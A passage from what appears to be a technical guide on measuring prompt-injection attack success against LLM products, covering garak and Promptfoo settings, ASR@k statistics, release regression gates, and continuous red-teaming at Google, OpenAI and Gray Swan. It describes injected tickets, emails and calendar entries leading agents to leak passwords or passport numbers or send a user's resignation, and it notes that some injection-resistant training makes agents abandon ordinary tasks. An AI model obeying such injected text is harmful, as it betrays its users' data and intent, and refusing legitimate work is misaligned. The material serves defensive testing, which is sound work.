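| Anonymous chatbot | Seconds of a script's time | The company, which may be unable to link attempts to one person | Hundreds to thousands |
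| Logged-in user | Little effort, but a risk of losing the account | The company, which can link attempts to the account | Tens to hundreds per account |
| API customer | Cents or less in fees | The model provider, which also has payment details | Thousands, or more with several accounts |
| Hidden instruction in a web page | Almost nothing per reading | The site's owner, visitors who inspect the page, and the companies running the agents | One or a few per agent, but thousands across all agents |
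| Targeted email | The work of writing a convincing message | The recipient, the mail provider and any security software | One to about ten |

The estimate for API customers applies to attacks on the model itself, including rehearsals for an attack on someone else's product. After a good rehearsal, an attacker may need only one or two attempts at the real target, so a low k in the table doesn't mean the risk is low.

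A company can replace part of this guesswork with its own data. The team behind the support assistant could leave its monitoring on during a red-team exercise and record how many tickets the testers file before someone notices and blocks the account. If this usually takes about 30 tickets, ASR@30 is a reasonable estimate of the risk from an attacker with one account. If a stranger can open ten accounts without the company linking them, ASR@300 is a better estimate. If nobody notices 1,000 tickets with hidden white text, the company has no reason to assume that a real attacker would be stopped sooner.

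## How garak, Promptfoo and similar tools run an attack suite

Measuring ASR@30 for 100 scenarios takes 3,000 attempts, so a team needs software to send, score and count them. Two open-source programs can do most of this work. garak, maintained by NVIDIA and outside contributors, sends a large library of known attacks. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, uses a language model to write attacks on a particular application. By default, neither makes 30 attempts per scenario, and their success rates measure different things.

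### One garak run from start to finish

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a design modelled on Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending them packets and analysing the responses. garak sends prompts instead. As of early December 2026, the current version, 0.18.0, has more than 190 probes, each a set of prompts that tests for one kind of weakness.

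To start a run, garak connects to the target through a component called a generator. The target can be a model on the tester's machine, a commercial API, or any web address that accepts and returns text. For a web address, the tester writes a short configuration file with the address, the access key and the format of requests and replies. The team behind the support assistant should connect through the product's web address so that the attacks pass through the product's filters. If the team connects to the bare model instead, it has to supply the product's system prompt, because garak otherwise uses a placeholder.

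The probes then supply the attacks. Some use old role-play jailbreaks, some hide instructions in encoded text, and some try to make a coding assistant recommend software packages that don't exist. Optional components called buffs can paraphrase, translate or encode a prompt before the generator sends it. Probes with an adjustable number of prompts aim for at most 256. Garak sends each prompt five times by default because a single test "isn't very informative", according to its *FAQ*.

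Detectors score each reply between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hit, or successful attack. Some detectors search for keywords. Another checks for invented packages by looking up each recommended name in the public index of Python packages. Others are classifiers trained to recognize, for example, toxic text. Derczynski and colleagues warn that keyword detectors find only the failures they were written for, and that checking a detector's accuracy may require labelling new replies for each model.

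By default, garak runs its probes one after another, applies the detectors recommended for each probe, and passes the detectors' scores to an evaluator that counts passes and failures. The run produces a summary page, a full log and a separate "hit log" of successful attacks.

None of the standard probes is written to test whether the support assistant leaks its password. To test for that, the team would have to add two short pieces of Python code: a probe that files the white-text ticket and a detector that searches the reply for a fake password.

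Some probes adapt to the target's replies. For an early one, Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had provoked another model into toxic replies. It then held twenty conversations with each of seven models, drawing about 100 replies from each. The share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0 percent, or a single reply, for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 percent for OPT 6.7B, an open model. Such a weak attacker can easily make a product look safe, as Google's tests with weaker and stronger attacking models showed. Later versions of garak added stronger methods, including attacks that build up over a conversation.

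### What garak's pass rate counts

For each pair of probe and detector, garak prints a result such as 840/840. The first number is how many replies passed, and the second is how many garak scored. At five replies per prompt, 840 replies come from 168 prompts. The attack success rate printed beside this result is the share of replies that failed, so it is an attempt-level ASR. However, garak's logs use "attempt" differently. Garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* explains that an attempt is one prompt together with all the replies to it, so a log with 168 garak attempts records 840 attempts in the sense used so far.

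garak's *Reporting* acknowledges that this pooled rate understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The report therefore also gives hit@k, which is the same measure as ASR@k but calculated for each prompt instead of each scenario. It uses the group-counting estimator that Chen and colleagues developed for code-writing models. With default settings, the report shows hit@1 and hit@5. A tester can add values in between, but can't get hit@30 without raising the number of replies per prompt to at least 30.

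Five tries are too few to reliably find rare failures. If the white-text ticket works 5 percent of the time, five tries have a 23 percent chance of revealing the leak. Two tries, the minimum garak recommends for faster runs, have about a 10 percent chance. The team would need 45 tries for a 90 percent chance.

A default run can already take 80,000 requests or more. Raising the setting from five replies per prompt to 45 for every probe would turn 80,000 requests into 720,000, so it makes more sense to raise it only for the few probes that cover the worst outcomes.

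A clean result in a garak report can look stronger than it is because garak leaves replies it can't score out of the total. A target that returned no usable replies would therefore have no failures. In a breakdown by attack goal, this case appears as 0 out of 0.

Garak also calculates a confidence interval if there are at least 30 results. It uses bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the recorded results and measuring how much the success rate varies between them. If the results include no successes, neither will any sample, so both ends of the interval will be zero unless garak has error rates for the detector and corrects for them. The rule of three is more informative in this case. For 250 independent replies with no success, it gives an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the average success rate.

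### Grades based on other models

A pass rate of 90 percent may be excellent on a hard probe and poor on an easy one. garak's *Calibration* describes how the tool adjusts for this by running the same probes on a "bag" of recent models. For each pair of probe and detector, it calculates the average pass rate of these models and the standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. The target's Z-score is then:

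Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate) / standard deviation

If the reference models have an average pass rate of 88 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points, a target with a pass rate of 97.6 percent has a Z-score of +1.2. garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score to grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). For Z-scores, the top 15 percent of expected scores count as "great" and the bottom 15 percent as "terrible". By default, garak grades a group of probes by its lowest result, so a good average can't hide a serious failure.

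A product can get a good Z-score with a bad pass rate if the other models did even worse. The bag consists mainly of open models of various sizes, with at most two from the same provider. A finished product with input and output filters should usually beat bare models, so a high grade is a modest achievement. The maintainers update the bag from time to time, so a product's Z-score can change between runs even if its pass rate doesn't.

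The calibration makes each probe's results easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the whole run a benchmark. According to the FAQ, the results are not scientifically valid, because scores from different probes have no common scale. Derczynski and colleagues also argue that fixed collections of prompts lose value as developers train their models to handle them. A high pass rate on jailbreaks from 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks from 2026.

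### One Promptfoo run from start to finish

A Promptfoo run begins with a description of the application, called the "purpose". For the support assistant, the team would explain who files tickets, which systems the assistant can use and what it must never reveal. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls this the most important part of the setup, because it guides both the model that writes the attacks and the model that grades the replies. If the team leaves out that customers may ask about their own orders, the grader may report an ordinary answer as a data leak.

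Each plugin then generates test inputs for one kind of failure, such as revealing the system prompt, leaking personal data or following instructions hidden in a document. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* gives a default of five inputs per plugin. Teams can also write their own rules, for example that the assistant must not disclose another customer's ticket, and Promptfoo generates attacks on each rule. It can repeat the tests for different types of user, such as an ordinary customer and an administrator.

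*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, shows how these plugins can test an application's access controls. An attacker without permission to use a tool may persuade the model to use it for them. NVISO combined three plugins, which test access to functions, access to data and the limits of each user's role. It aimed for complete coverage of access control, but at the default setting the three plugins generate only 15 inputs in total, too few to show that coverage is complete.

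Strategies determine how Promptfoo delivers each input. Static strategies make a fixed change, such as encoding the text. Dynamic strategies use an attacking model that reads the replies and revises its approach, and multi-turn strategies do this over a conversation. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* estimates that most static strategies raise the attack success rate by 20 to 30 percent and most multi-turn ones by 70 to 90 percent. These are the vendor's own figures, and the actual gain will depend on the product.

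By default, Promptfoo sends each input unchanged and also uses it in two dynamic strategies. One, called Meta-Agent, tries different types of attack and keeps track of which have failed. The other combines several published jailbreak techniques.

An LLM grades the replies, and the team can add instructions and examples to correct its mistakes. One setting chooses the model that writes the attacks and grades the replies, so a team that wants a separate judge has to configure one. The final report lists the type and severity of each vulnerability, the attack that exposed it and possible remedies. Each plugin has a default severity, which the team may need to raise for a leaked password.

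### Settings for repeats, retries and conversations

Several settings seem to control how many times an attack runs, but only some of them add attempts at the same scenario.

| Setting | Usual value | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| garak: `generations` | 5 | Number of times garak sends each prompt |
| Promptfoo: `numTests` | 5 | Number of different inputs per plugin |
| Promptfoo: `repeat` | 1 | Number of times each test runs |
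| Promptfoo: `numIterations` | 10 for Meta-Agent | Most tries in one adaptive search |
| Promptfoo: `maxTurns` | 5 or 10, depending on the strategy | Most attacker messages in one conversation |
| Promptfoo: `retry` | Off | Replays attacks that worked in earlier scans |

With default settings, garak sends each prompt five times without changing the text, so a run can measure success rates up to k = 5. Promptfoo tries an unchanged input once, so k = 1. Its Meta-Agent search makes up to ten attempts from the same input, and each attempt can use what earlier ones revealed. If a report combines these two Promptfoo results into a single success rate, it mixes results from one attempt with results from up to ten.

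Ten tries is a low limit for an adaptive attack, and would have missed at least half of the successes in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy* explains how to raise the limit, for example to 50. The search can also end early if the attacking model classifies the target as secure, so a target can pass before all ten tries are used.

Dynamic strategies normally stop at the first success. This saves money, but the record can't show how reliably an attack works. The conversational strategies Crescendo and GOAT can be set to continue to the last turn. According to Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy*, the log then keeps every successful attack, but the verdict is still based on the first. These successes come from the same conversation, so a team shouldn't count them as independent.

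During a conversation, Promptfoo sends the entire history with each new message by default. If the product stores the conversation itself, the tester has to change this setting and make sure that each test starts a new session.

Promptfoo's *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy* describes a memory designed to let later tests reuse tactics that worked earlier in the scan. A real attacker would also reuse what worked, so this is a sensible way to find flaws. But it makes the results depend on the order of the tests, and the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to them.

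Promptfoo's retry strategy adds inputs that exposed a flaw in an earlier scan of the same target, according to its *Retry Strategy* page. The name is misleading, because the strategy doesn't repeat an attack that has just failed. Adding the old inputs is useful for checking old flaws, but it distorts the overall success rate. If a scan has ten new inputs that each work 2 percent of the time, and the team adds ten old ones that each work half the time, the expected success rate rises from 2 to 26 percent, although the product hasn't changed. The team should therefore report the old attacks separately.

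A team can repeat attempts with the same text by using the `repeat` setting, which Promptfoo's *Command line* defines as the number of times to run each test. A team that does this should also turn off Promptfoo's cache.

### Fifty inputs, five repeats and six successes

Suppose the support team sends 50 fixed inputs five times each and records six successes in 250 attempts. In one version of the log, two inputs succeeded three times each. In the other, six inputs succeeded once each. garak would report:

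| Measure | Two inputs broke | Six inputs broke |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that passed | 244 of 250 | 244 of 250 |
| Pooled attack success rate | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| hit@1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| hit@2, if the team requests it | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| hit@5 | 4% | 12% |

The two logs have the same pass rate, Z-score and both grades. Only hit@k for k above 1 differs, and it makes the second log look worse because three times as many inputs eventually worked. An attacker with only one chance might prefer the first product, where the best inputs worked in three of five tries instead of one in five.

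With `repeat` set to 5, Promptfoo would also make 250 runs. If the team counts each run separately, both logs have 244 passes and six failures, a pass rate of 97.6 percent. The team has to group the runs by input to see whether two or six inputs failed.

Sending each input only once would have given far less information. If the observed rates are the true ones, a single pass would produce 1.2 successes on average with either product. It would produce none 16 percent of the time with the first product and 26 percent of the time with the second.

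The two logs also differ in how precisely they estimate the attack success rate. A bootstrap that treats all 250 replies as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 4.4 percent for both. But replies to the same input tend to succeed or fail together, so if the team wants to generalize to other inputs of the same kind, it should resample whole inputs. This widens the interval for the log with two broken inputs to 0–6 percent.

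Either tool may count several inputs for the same scenario. Suppose the 50 inputs are ten wordings of each of five attack goals. The six broken inputs could all belong to one goal or be spread across all five. Hit@5 is 12 percent in either case, but the scenario-level ASR, with 50 attempts per scenario, could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent.

### Calculating ASR@k from the logs

An older garak report may not include hit@k, and a team may want to group the results by scenario even if it does. The team can do both calculations from the full log, which stores every prompt, reply and score. The hit log isn't enough because it leaves out failed attacks.

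1. Keep only the log entries with status 2, which have both replies and scores. garak writes an entry when the replies arrive and another after scoring, so counting both would double the total.
2. Choose the unit. For each prompt or scenario, count the scored replies (n) and those with a score at or above the threshold (c).
3. Apply the group-counting estimator to each unit.
4. Average the results over all the units, including those with no successes.

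For a prompt with one success in five replies, the estimate for k = 2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. Six such prompts and 44 with no successes average 4.8 percent, as in the table.

If a scenario has several wordings, the estimate for k below n assumes an attacker who picks at random from all the recorded tries. An attacker who always starts with the best wording would succeed more often than the estimate. In its breakdown by attack goal, garak counts a reply once for each detector that scores it, so 250 replies scored by two detectors count as 500 evaluations. The team should therefore use only one detector per attempt or decide in advance how to combine several.

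garak leaves out any prompt with fewer than k usable replies and reports how many prompts remain. If hit@5 covers 30 of 50 prompts, the missing 20 could be the ones on which the product behaved most strangely, so the team should look at them before comparing the score with one from another run.

The same method works for Promptfoo's fixed inputs once the team has grouped the repeated runs. For an adaptive strategy, the team has to count each whole search as one attempt. Five Meta-Agent searches of up to ten tries each therefore give an estimate of the success rate for up to five searches, not an ASR@50.

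### Which tool fits which test

In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, Webster recommends Promptfoo for testing applications and agents, and garak for checking models for known weaknesses. Webster co-founded Promptfoo and so has a stake in the comparison. Its description of garak as focused on single-turn replies is out of date, because the current version has several conversational attacks and a probe for agents.

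Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that garak didn't deal with problems in the wider system, such as insufficient access controls. Promptfoo has many plugins for such problems, including tests of whether a coding agent reads secret files or weakens the checks on its own work. Promptfoo is the better starting point for the support assistant, because the main risks come from the assistant's tools and data. A team choosing between several models for a new product might start with garak, since it can send the same attacks to each.

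| | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Mostly a library of known ones | Mostly written for the application |
| Default attempts | Five per prompt | One per unchanged input, plus adaptive searches |
| Conversations | Some probes | Several strategies |
| Agents and tools | Limited, but extendable | Many plugins |
| Rerunning a test | Same version and settings | Save the generated inputs; searches still vary |
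| ASR@k | Included, per prompt | Calculated from grouped results |

Garak and Promptfoo are both free, so the cost of a run depends more on the settings than on the tool. A default garak run of 80,000 requests would cost about $6,400 at eight cents each, the average cost per email in the OpenClaw challenge. Promptfoo with 20 plugins would generate 100 inputs. Sending each once and running a Meta-Agent search of up to ten tries on each would take at most 1,100 requests, or $88 at the same rate, not counting the second dynamic strategy. Every adaptive try also requires calls to the attacking model and the grader. The garak run would cost far less on a bare model, which is usually much cheaper to query than an agent.

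Runs are easier to reproduce with garak's fixed prompts, though the target's replies still vary. A team using Promptfoo can generate its inputs once, save them and send them again to the next version of the product. It can't do this with an adaptive search, because the attacking model responds to whatever the product writes. A team could keep a fixed set of inputs for comparing versions and run new adaptive searches to look for unknown flaws.

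Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) is an open-source Python library that suits testers who want to design the procedure themselves. It has components for connecting to a target, rewriting prompts, running attacks and scoring replies. The tester writes a script that combines these components and sets the number of attempts and when to stop. It is well suited to a test such as 800 adaptive attempts followed by 200 repeats of the best ticket, but it takes more programming than either scanner.

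A team can test which tool finds more flaws in its own product, which feature lists don't show. It can plant several known weaknesses in a test copy, such as a fake password that the assistant can read and a missing permission check. It can then give each tool the same number of requests, count how many of the weaknesses each finds, and have a person check the reported successes. Without that check, a tool could appear to find more weaknesses because its detector or grader is more lenient.

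### OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. This creates a conflict of interest because companies use Promptfoo to decide whether a model is safe enough for their product, and OpenAI sells some of the models they are comparing. Promptfoo also uses an OpenAI model by default to write attacks and grade replies.

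Webster and D'Angelo respond in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software will remain open source and continue to support models from many providers. OpenAI also promises to keep developing the open-source project. These commitments let outsiders read the code and test any model they like, but they don't guarantee that the attacks work equally well on every company's models. Part of the process, including the default Meta-Agent strategy, runs on Promptfoo's servers. A team can instead generate attacks on its own machine, which avoids sending a description of its product to an outside service, but Promptfoo warns that this usually lowers the attacks' quality.

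The acquisition is not evidence that the results are biased. A team can check for bias by saving a set of generated attacks, running it on models from different companies, and grading the replies with a second judge from another provider. If the two judges rank the models differently, people should label a sample of the replies. The team should also have a different model write some of the attacks, since changing the judge won't reveal whether the original attacks favoured one company.

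garak isn't fully independent either, because NVIDIA also develops language models and software for adding safeguards to them. Its fixed prompts and complete logs make outside checks easier, but someone still has to carry them out.

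## Running attack tests on a schedule and at every release

A clean garak or Promptfoo run goes out of date as soon as a developer edits the system prompt or the company moves to a newer model. Network security teams had this problem long before LLMs, so they automated their attacks and ran them repeatedly.

### Where breach and attack simulation comes from

In a traditional red-team exercise, experts try to break into a company's network and the company fixes what they find. MITRE's *Testing Your Network Defenses by Imitating Malicious Adversaries* describes such exercises as very effective, but slow and too expensive for many organizations. In 2015, MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, began writing software to automate them. The program, CALDERA, runs inside a network and imitates an intruder. It uses techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what real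 attackers do, and chooses each step based on what earlier steps uncovered. The company can leave its antivirus software on, so the test covers the defences it normally uses.

These tests check detection as well as prevention. Miller (2017), in *CALDERA Automating Adversary Emulation*, suggests that defenders ask whether they noticed the intruder, how far it got and what they could improve, then make those improvements and run the attack again.

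By 2018, analysts at the research firm Gartner were publishing advice on "breach and attack simulation" tools. They found security testing so difficult that many specialists didn't attempt it, according to Security Boulevard's *Our Threat Testing and BAS Papers Are Out!* (2018). The term is loose, and APNIC's *Breach and Attack Simulation tools* (2022) applies it to any simulation of an attacker's activities "with some degree of automation". Commercial platforms now sell libraries of techniques and ready-made scenarios, as *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) explains, and several free tools exist besides CALDERA.

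### What carries over to LLM products

The basic routine works for LLM products too. A team can keep a library of attacks, run it with every safeguard switched on, and check whether anyone noticed the attacks. MITRE (2026) describes attack scenarios for AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and plans to add them to its CALDERA tool.

Test results are harder to interpret for an LLM product than for a network. A simulated attack on a network usually gives the same result until something changes, so if it worked yesterday and fails today, someone has probably fixed something. An attack on an LLM product can work one day and fail the next without any change to the product.

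Fixes are also less certain than for network attacks that exploit a known software flaw, which the vendor can often patch. The white-text ticket exploits the model's general difficulty in separating instructions from data, so there is no faulty line of code to replace. The support team can add a filter or reword the system prompt, but either change may only lower the success rate. Removing the assistant's access to the password is closer to a patch.

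Retraining the model can reduce the risk, but may also make the product worse at its job. *PIPETTE* trained two small open models to resist injections and then gave them 97 ordinary tasks with no attack. One training method cut the share that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40 to 15 percent. An agent that stops working whenever a document looks suspicious will do well in an attack test, so a recurring suite also needs harmless tasks. OWASP calls this positive testing.

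### How much a new version or a new prompt can change

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports how a model upgrade changed the results of a stored set of attacks. Google DeepMind used 1,799 prompts containing injections written for Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model and 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks.

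A new model can also be easier to attack than the one it replaces. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.8 as less robust to injection than its predecessor, and Opus 5.5 became more robust to injections in web pages but less robust to those in pasted text. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. A team therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer.

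Changing a few sentences in the prompt can affect attack success as much as changing the model. In one of Google's tests, the attacker hid instructions in a calendar event to make Gemini 2.5 reveal the user's passport number. The best attack worked in 94.6 percent of conversations. When the researchers added a warning not to reveal private information, the best attack worked in only 6.2 percent. The warning's position also seems to matter. On Gemini 2.0, the warning worked well when placed after the retrieved text, while a description of injection attacks placed before that text helped only slightly. A developer who tidies a prompt by moving all the safety instructions to the top could therefore undo most of their effect.

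(The warning would also stop an assistant from sharing private information when its user wanted it to, which is another reason to include harmless tasks in the suite.)

### A recurring programme, step by step

The work starts with a threat model, a list of what an attacker might want and how they could reach it. OWASP recommends listing every tool, data source and route by which outside text can enter the product. For the support assistant, these routes include tickets, attachments, help articles and database query results. The team also records which of them it hasn't tested, because OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings.

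From this list, the team builds a regression suite, a set of scenarios and saved attack texts that stays the same between runs so that a different result points to a change in the product. The suite should include every attack that has worked before and several harmless tasks. OWASP suggests setting aside, rather than deleting, attacks whose risk the company has accepted. For example, revealing the system prompt may be harmless until someone puts an access key in it.

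Some checks don't need a model. The team can send a forbidden request straight to the password tool and confirm that the tool rejects it. This test takes little compute and should give the same result every time, so even one failure deserves attention.

The fixed suite can detect only the return of old weaknesses, so the team also runs fresh adaptive searches to find new ones. The success rates of these searches don't form a reliable trend, because the attacker changes from one search to the next. The team can add any attack it finds to the fixed suite.

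Five kinds of event should trigger a run:

| Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model version | The full fixed suite and new adaptive searches |
| Edited system prompt | The full fixed suite, including the harmless tasks |
| New tool or data source | New scenarios for that route, then the full suite |
| Newly published attack | The attack, adapted to the product, on the most serious scenarios |
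| A date in the calendar | A small run every night or week, and a full one every month or quarter |

Scheduled tests cover changes the company didn't make, such as a provider updating a model under the same name. The intervals in the table are a starting point. A product that can send payments needs more frequent tests than one that only answers questions about opening hours.

The team should run most of these tests on a staging copy with the production configuration but invented customers, because a successful injection will make the agent carry out the harmful action. The team can then run a few harmless attacks on the live product to confirm that it behaves like the staging copy and that the monitoring works.

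When an attack succeeds, someone has to check that the judge was right, replay the attack to estimate how often it works, and decide how serious the outcome would be. OWASP asks testers to report the success rate along with the steps to reproduce the attack. If an alert reliably stops leaked data before it can be used, the company may decide to accept the risk.

Retesting a fix takes more attempts than finding the flaw did, because a single replay of the attack will probably fail whether or not the fix worked. If the white-text ticket worked 5 percent of the time before the team added a filter, the team needs 59 failed replays in a row to rule out the old success rate at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The team should also try new wordings, because the filter may block only that ticket.

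### The statistics of a regression gate

A regression gate stops a release automatically if a test result is worse than an agreed limit. Setting the limit is difficult because the gate should be triggered by real changes but not by random variation in the results.

Suppose attacks succeed in 3 of 200 attempts against the current version of the assistant and 8 of 200 against the new version. The success rate has risen from 1.5 to 4 percent, but there were only 11 successes in total. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, each success would be equally likely to fall in either run, much like 11 tosses of a coin, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would happen about 22 percent of the time. The new version may well be worse, but the second run would need 12 successes to count as clear evidence of a change by the usual 5 percent standard.

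A team can work out beforehand how many attempts it needs. If the old success rate is p₁ and the new one is p₂, the standard approximation for the number of attempts in each run is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 1 to 3 percent, the formula gives about 765 attempts, and a slightly more exact version gives about 770. The required number of attempts grows quickly as the change gets smaller.

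| Rise in success rate per attempt | Attempts needed in each run |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | about 280 |
| 1% to 3% | about 770 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |

Each email in the OpenClaw challenge cost eight cents on average. At that price, a run of 770 attempts costs about $62, and doing this every night would cost roughly $22,500 a year. Many teams will therefore prefer a smaller nightly run and a large one before each release.

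A long record of earlier runs reduces the number of attempts a new test needs. If hundreds of past runs have established that the normal attack success rate is 1 percent, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new run. A test with 300 attempts and an alarm at seven or more successful attacks would then give a false alarm about 3 percent of the time and detect a rise to a 3 percent success rate about 80 percent of the time.

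These calculations assume that attempts are independent and that both runs use the same inputs the same number of times, so differences between scenarios add no extra noise to the comparison. If the team writes new inputs for each run, the success rate can change just because the new attacks are better or worse.

A team that compares each release only with the one before can also miss a gradual rise in the attack success rate. It might accept an increase from 1 to 1.5 percent, then from 1.5 to 2, and eventually reach 5 percent without triggering an alert. Comparing each release with a fixed reference version as well would show the total increase.

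### False alarms and confirmation runs

A 5 percent false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a gate that runs once per release. If the gate runs every night, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the product never changes, and the chance of at least one in any two weeks is 51 percent. Similarly, a stranger with a 5 percent chance of getting a password from each ticket has a 51 percent chance of getting it within fourteen tickets.

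Setting a separate limit for each scenario leads to more false alarms. With 100 scenarios and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, a run averages five false alarms. Engineers who receive that many will soon start ignoring them.

A confirmation run keeps most false alarms from blocking a release. When the gate raises an alarm, the software repeats the test with new attempts and blocks the release only if the second run fails too. If each run has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, both will fail by chance only 0.25 percent of the time, or about once a year for a nightly gate. However, the second run also makes the gate miss more real changes. If each run has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change, the chance that both detect it is only 64 percent. This matters less for a nightly test, because a lasting change has about a 95 percent chance of being confirmed within three nights. Before a release,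 the team has only one opportunity to catch it and should make the confirmation run larger.

The team has to set the rule for reruns in advance. If it reruns a failed gate until the gate passes, a serious regression will probably get through, for the same reason that repeated attempts help an attacker get past a refusal. Suppose each run independently has an 80 percent chance of catching the problem. There is then a 67 percent chance that at least one of five runs will miss it.

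### Different limits for different outcomes

A single limit for the whole suite can hide a serious change in one scenario. Suppose the 200 attempts consist of 20 attempts at each of ten scenarios. In the first run, the three successes are spread over three minor scenarios. In the second, all eight are password leaks. The change in the total from 3 to 8 is still weak evidence that the product has become less secure. But a change from 0 of 20 to 8 of 20 in a given scenario would happen by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time, or 3 percent after allowing for a change in any of the ten.

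The limit should also depend on the harm. OWASP warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome just because it is rare. If an attack is confirmed to have leaked a password or deleted a customer record even once, that is a good reason to block the release. The team doesn't need a statistical comparison, because one success proves that the attack can work.

If the gate had zero tolerance for every outcome, it would block most releases, and the team would probably switch it off. For example, if an attack produces a rude reply in 1 percent of attempts, a test of 200 attempts has an 87 percent chance of producing at least one. For outcomes like this, a limit based on the product's normal rate makes more sense.

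Test results need careful interpretation even when a single severe outcome is enough to block a release. If a password leak has a 0.1 percent chance per attempt, a run of 300 attempts will find it about 26 percent of the time, so roughly three in four releases with that flaw would pass. A blocked release may therefore be no worse than the version already in use. The team should also replay the attack on the live version, because blocking the release does not protect current customers.

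### How a fixed suite goes stale

A fixed attack suite becomes easier to pass as developers patch the weaknesses it tests for and train models on published attacks. A falling attack success rate can then mean that the product has become safer, that the attacks have become outdated, or both.

Google's automated red teaming runs adaptive attacks continuously on past, current and future versions of Gemini. When the success rate of its stored attacks fell from 92 to 18 percent, the researchers also ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the best attack text from each search made the model reveal a passport number.

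| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Tree of Attacks with Pruning rewrites the text along several branches and drops the least promising ones. Actor-Critic uses a second model to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random characters and keeps those that make success more likely.

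Training cut the average attack success rate by about 47 percentage points, and the random-character attacks almost stopped working. But the best attack on the calendar tool was nearly as effective as before. The model may have done worse there than with email because the calendar tool was not part of the training. Shi and colleagues say that if they had tested with only the stored attacks, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

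These results are for the models without the other safeguards in Google's products, and both models are now old. They also measure only the best text from each search, so they reflect a well-prepared attacker rather than an average attempt.

In *PISmith* (2026), every static attack failed on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, while an attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded 95 percent of the time. Extra tries may explain part of this gap, since the trained attacker had up to ten and the static attacks had only one.

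A team can keep a stale suite to check that old flaws haven't returned, as long as it doesn't present the result as a measure of overall security. A fixed suite may be stale if its attack success rate stays near zero while new searches keep finding successful attacks. CAISI staff similarly spent several days repairing faulty scenarios in AgentDojo and adding new ones, such as running a program from an unknown web address, before they trusted the framework to cover the main risks.

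### Continuous programmes at OpenAI and Gray Swan

OpenAI built a similar cycle around Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, and the attacker revises its text before a final attempt. The attacker also has access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders don't, and this should help OpenAI find weaknesses before other people do.

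The attacker found methods that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one example, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released the update to all Atlas users in December 2025.

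This shows that a large developer can use newly discovered attacks to fix a live product. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so it is unclear how much safer the update made Atlas. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Most companies can't copy the central part of the programme because they use somebody else's model and can't retrain it, but they can still use new attacks to improve their own filters, permissions and prompts.

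Public contests are another source of new attacks. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November so that participants couldn't spend the whole contest refining attacks on the same few.

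Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that when the first Arena opened in September 2024, skilled participants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. He says that models have since become much more robust and that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Fredrikson's company sells this kind of testing, but his claim is plausible. If skilled attackers are scarce, a team should save them for new features and serious scenarios and automate the repeated tests.

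### When thousands of attacks are nearly the same

A continuous programme can collect thousands of successful attacks, but their number is a poor measure of how many weaknesses they cover. *PIPETTE* tested this in November 2026 by running two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282.

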